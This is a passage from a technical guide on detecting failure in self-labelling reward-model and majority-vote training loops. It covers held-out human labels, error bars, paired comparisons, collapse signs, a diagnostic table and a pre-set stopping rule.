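It is also uncertain how long one measurement stays valid. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that fine-tuning stays close to linear when suitably penalised, which would keep the gradients nearly constant. But the theory by Yue and colleagues does not cover slowly averaged copies or loops that collect new data. *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation* (2026) extends the theory beyond a fixed dataset, but relies on very wide networks. In a loop with a changing policy, the developer would have to repeat the calculation as new responses arrive.

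### Human labels that stay out of training

A loop can pass every test so far and still be wrong, and the error can be detected only with labels from outside the loop. In the majority-vote runs of He, Zuo and colleagues, the reward for matching the model's own majority answer kept rising while accuracy on the true answers fell.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a measured accuracy p on n independent examples as

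√(p(1 − p) / n)

At 80% accuracy, the standard error is 1.8 percentage points with 500 labels and 0.9 with 2,000. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, so 500 labels are too few to distinguish 80% from 77%.

Comparing two rounds on the same examples detects smaller changes in accuracy, because examples that both models get right or both get wrong cancel out. Suppose that out of 500 pairs, the new model gets 10 right that the old one got wrong, and 20 wrong that the old one got right. Accuracy has fallen by 2 points, with a standard error of 1.1 points. The standard error would be about 2.5 points if each round had its own 500 pairs. By Miller's sample-size formula, detecting such a fall 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, takes about 1,200 shared pairs or 6,300 separate pairs per round.

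These figures assume independent examples. Comparisons of responses to the same prompt are not independent, and Miller found one benchmark where accounting for groups of related examples tripled the standard error. *A Calibrated Instrument* cites a 2026 finding by Messing that the standard errors reported in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

A reward model that samples written verdicts adds noise, which averaging reduces. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared two training runs on the same 500 programming tasks. The runs differed by 1.7 standard errors with one checkpoint from each run and by 3.5 after averaging over five successive checkpoints. In a self-labelling loop, averaging over rounds also delays detection of a sudden fall, so averaging several verdicts from the same round is safer.

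Repeated checks also make false alarms more likely. Twenty independent tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, would produce at least one false alarm 64% of the time. If the developer uses the held-out labels to choose the best round, those labels will slightly overestimate that round's accuracy. Measuring its accuracy on a second set of labels, kept unused until the end, avoids this.

### Groups, confidence and new responses

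Average accuracy can look fine even when accuracy on some groups has dropped sharply, so the held-out set should include groups where the theory predicts trouble, such as pairs whose more correct response is shorter, subjects with few human labels, and pairs on which the two starts disagreed. Each group needs enough labels of its own, since an accuracy of 80% measured on 100 labels has a standard error of 4 percentage points.

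A reward model can become overconfident before its accuracy falls. In the hard-label loop with p = 0.6, accuracy stays at 60% as the model's probability for A rises from 0.60 to 0.92, but the average Bradley–Terry penalty on new human labels rises from 0.67 to 1.06. The developer can detect this by recording that penalty and by checking whether people agree with 80% of the choices the model rates at a probability of 0.8.

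Vote counts need the same check. In *RESTRAIN* (2025), the share of correct majority answers fell almost linearly as the majority shrank. This supports using majority size as a measure of confidence, but the relationship was measured at one checkpoint and may change as training makes the votes more uniform.

A fixed test set also becomes outdated as the policy changes. In each round, the developer can collect perhaps 200 new human comparisons of the latest policy's responses and score them with both the old and the new reward model. If accuracy holds steady on the fixed set but falls on the new responses, the policy is producing responses that the reward model has not learned to judge. The developer can then add these comparisons to the training set, provided that the next test uses new ones.

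### Signs in the policy's answers

If the loop also trains a policy, the policy's answers provide warning signs that don't require labels. One is the share of questions on which at least 95% of the sampled answers are the same. Majority-vote rewards normally raise this share, as *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) also argues, so a rise alone does not show that accuracy has fallen.

The same answer appearing on many different questions is a worse sign. For questions with two possible answers, *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) measures this as the difference between the shares of questions that favour each answer. It is 0 when the answers are balanced and 1 when every question gets the same one. If 80 out of 100 questions favour one answer, the measure is 0.6, which is above the paper's threshold of 0.5 for counting a simulated run as collapsed.

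Tests in other subjects can miss this kind of failure. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues found that models trained on majority votes scored about the same on coding and general-knowledge tests before and after they collapsed in mathematics. Models trained to be certain got worse on those tests as well as in mathematics.

A bonus for rare answers can keep the samples varied, but its effect depends on where it enters the reward calculation. Hwang and Hwang used GRPO, a method that divides the rewards for a group of answers by their spread. Without a bonus, 66 to 79% of the eligible mathematics problems collapsed onto one answer by step 200. A bonus with coefficient 0.6 reduced this to at most 2% when they added it before the division, but left it at 62 to 77% when they added it afterwards. Adding the bonus before the division also lowered the accuracy of single answers to 37%, from 48% without a bonus.

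### Signs, causes and remedies

| Sign | Likely cause | Remedy | Supporting result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score changes shrink very slowly | Too little human weight on some inputs | Label those inputs or raise α | In the linear loop, the rate is at most 1 − α when the inputs match |
| Changes stay at noise level, but distant rounds move apart | Drift | Add human labels where the movement occurs | At rate 1, random errors add up without limit |
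| Two starts stay apart | Hard or sharpened labels | Use soft labels, or α above 1 − 1/s | The single-pair calculation; Hwang and Hwang on dependence on the start |
| Score gaps grow in a constant direction | Labels from later steps run ahead of the scores | Train on whole solutions, or use final outcomes | Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's theorem; Yue and colleagues; *Le Critique* on the bias of bootstrapped labels |
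| Scores swing back and forth by growing amounts | Each refit overshoots | Average slowly or take fewer steps per relabelling | Averaging stabilises any refit whose eigenvalues have real parts below 1 |
| All scores move towards each other | The penalty outweighs the human signal | Keep the original labels in every round and lower the penalty | Borup and Andersen's limit for self-distillation |
| Confidence rises but accuracy does not | Hard labels or majority votes | Soften the labels and recalibrate on human choices | The single-pair calculation |
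| The model's own reward rises while accuracy falls | The loop rewards agreement on wrong answers | Stop, restore an earlier model and add outside checks | He, Zuo and colleagues; Shafayat and colleagues |
| Accuracy falls only on new responses | The policy has moved away from the labelled data | Label current responses and keep a fixed outside share | Lee and Zrnic's condition on α |

The same sign can have several causes, so the table gives the first thing to check. For example, a slow refit and a weak human signal both make the changes shrink slowly, but more labels help only if the signal is weak.

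### A stopping rule

The developer should set the stopping rule before the run starts, including the largest acceptable loss of accuracy and a maximum number of rounds. If the loop renews its labels after every update, the developer should schedule checks by number of updates, perhaps one every 50.

Training should continue only if the test makes an unacceptable loss of accuracy unlikely. Finding no significant fall is not enough, because a small test set rarely shows one. Suppose the developer will accept a loss of up to 2 points, and the models from two rounds have equal accuracy but differ on 6% of the held-out pairs. With 500 pairs, the 95% interval for the change is ±2.1 points, so a loss of more than 2 points remains possible. With 2,000 pairs, the interval is ±1.1 points, and the round passes. Each round should be compared with the model from before self-labelling began, because a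 loss of half a point per round could stay within the limit in every comparison with the previous round and still add up to 5 points after ten rounds.

A workable rule is to stop and return to the last round that passed if any of the following happens:

- The interval for the change in accuracy since the start includes an unacceptable loss, and more labels do not rule it out.
- Accuracy falls more than two paired standard errors below the best earlier round, overall or in a group chosen in advance, and a second held-out set confirms the fall.
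- The average penalty on held-out human labels rises by more than its noise for two rounds in a row.
- Raw score gaps grow by a steady or increasing factor for several rounds.

Returning to an earlier round means restoring its weights and discarding the self-labels produced since then. Keeping those labels would train the next round on the same mistakes.

If none of these happens, the developer can stop and keep the latest passing model once score changes have stayed at noise level for three rounds and the differences between scores from distant rounds have stopped growing. The run also ends when it reaches the maximum number of rounds, even if accuracy is still rising. Continuing past that limit requires new human labels for the tests, including labels for some of the newest policy's responses.
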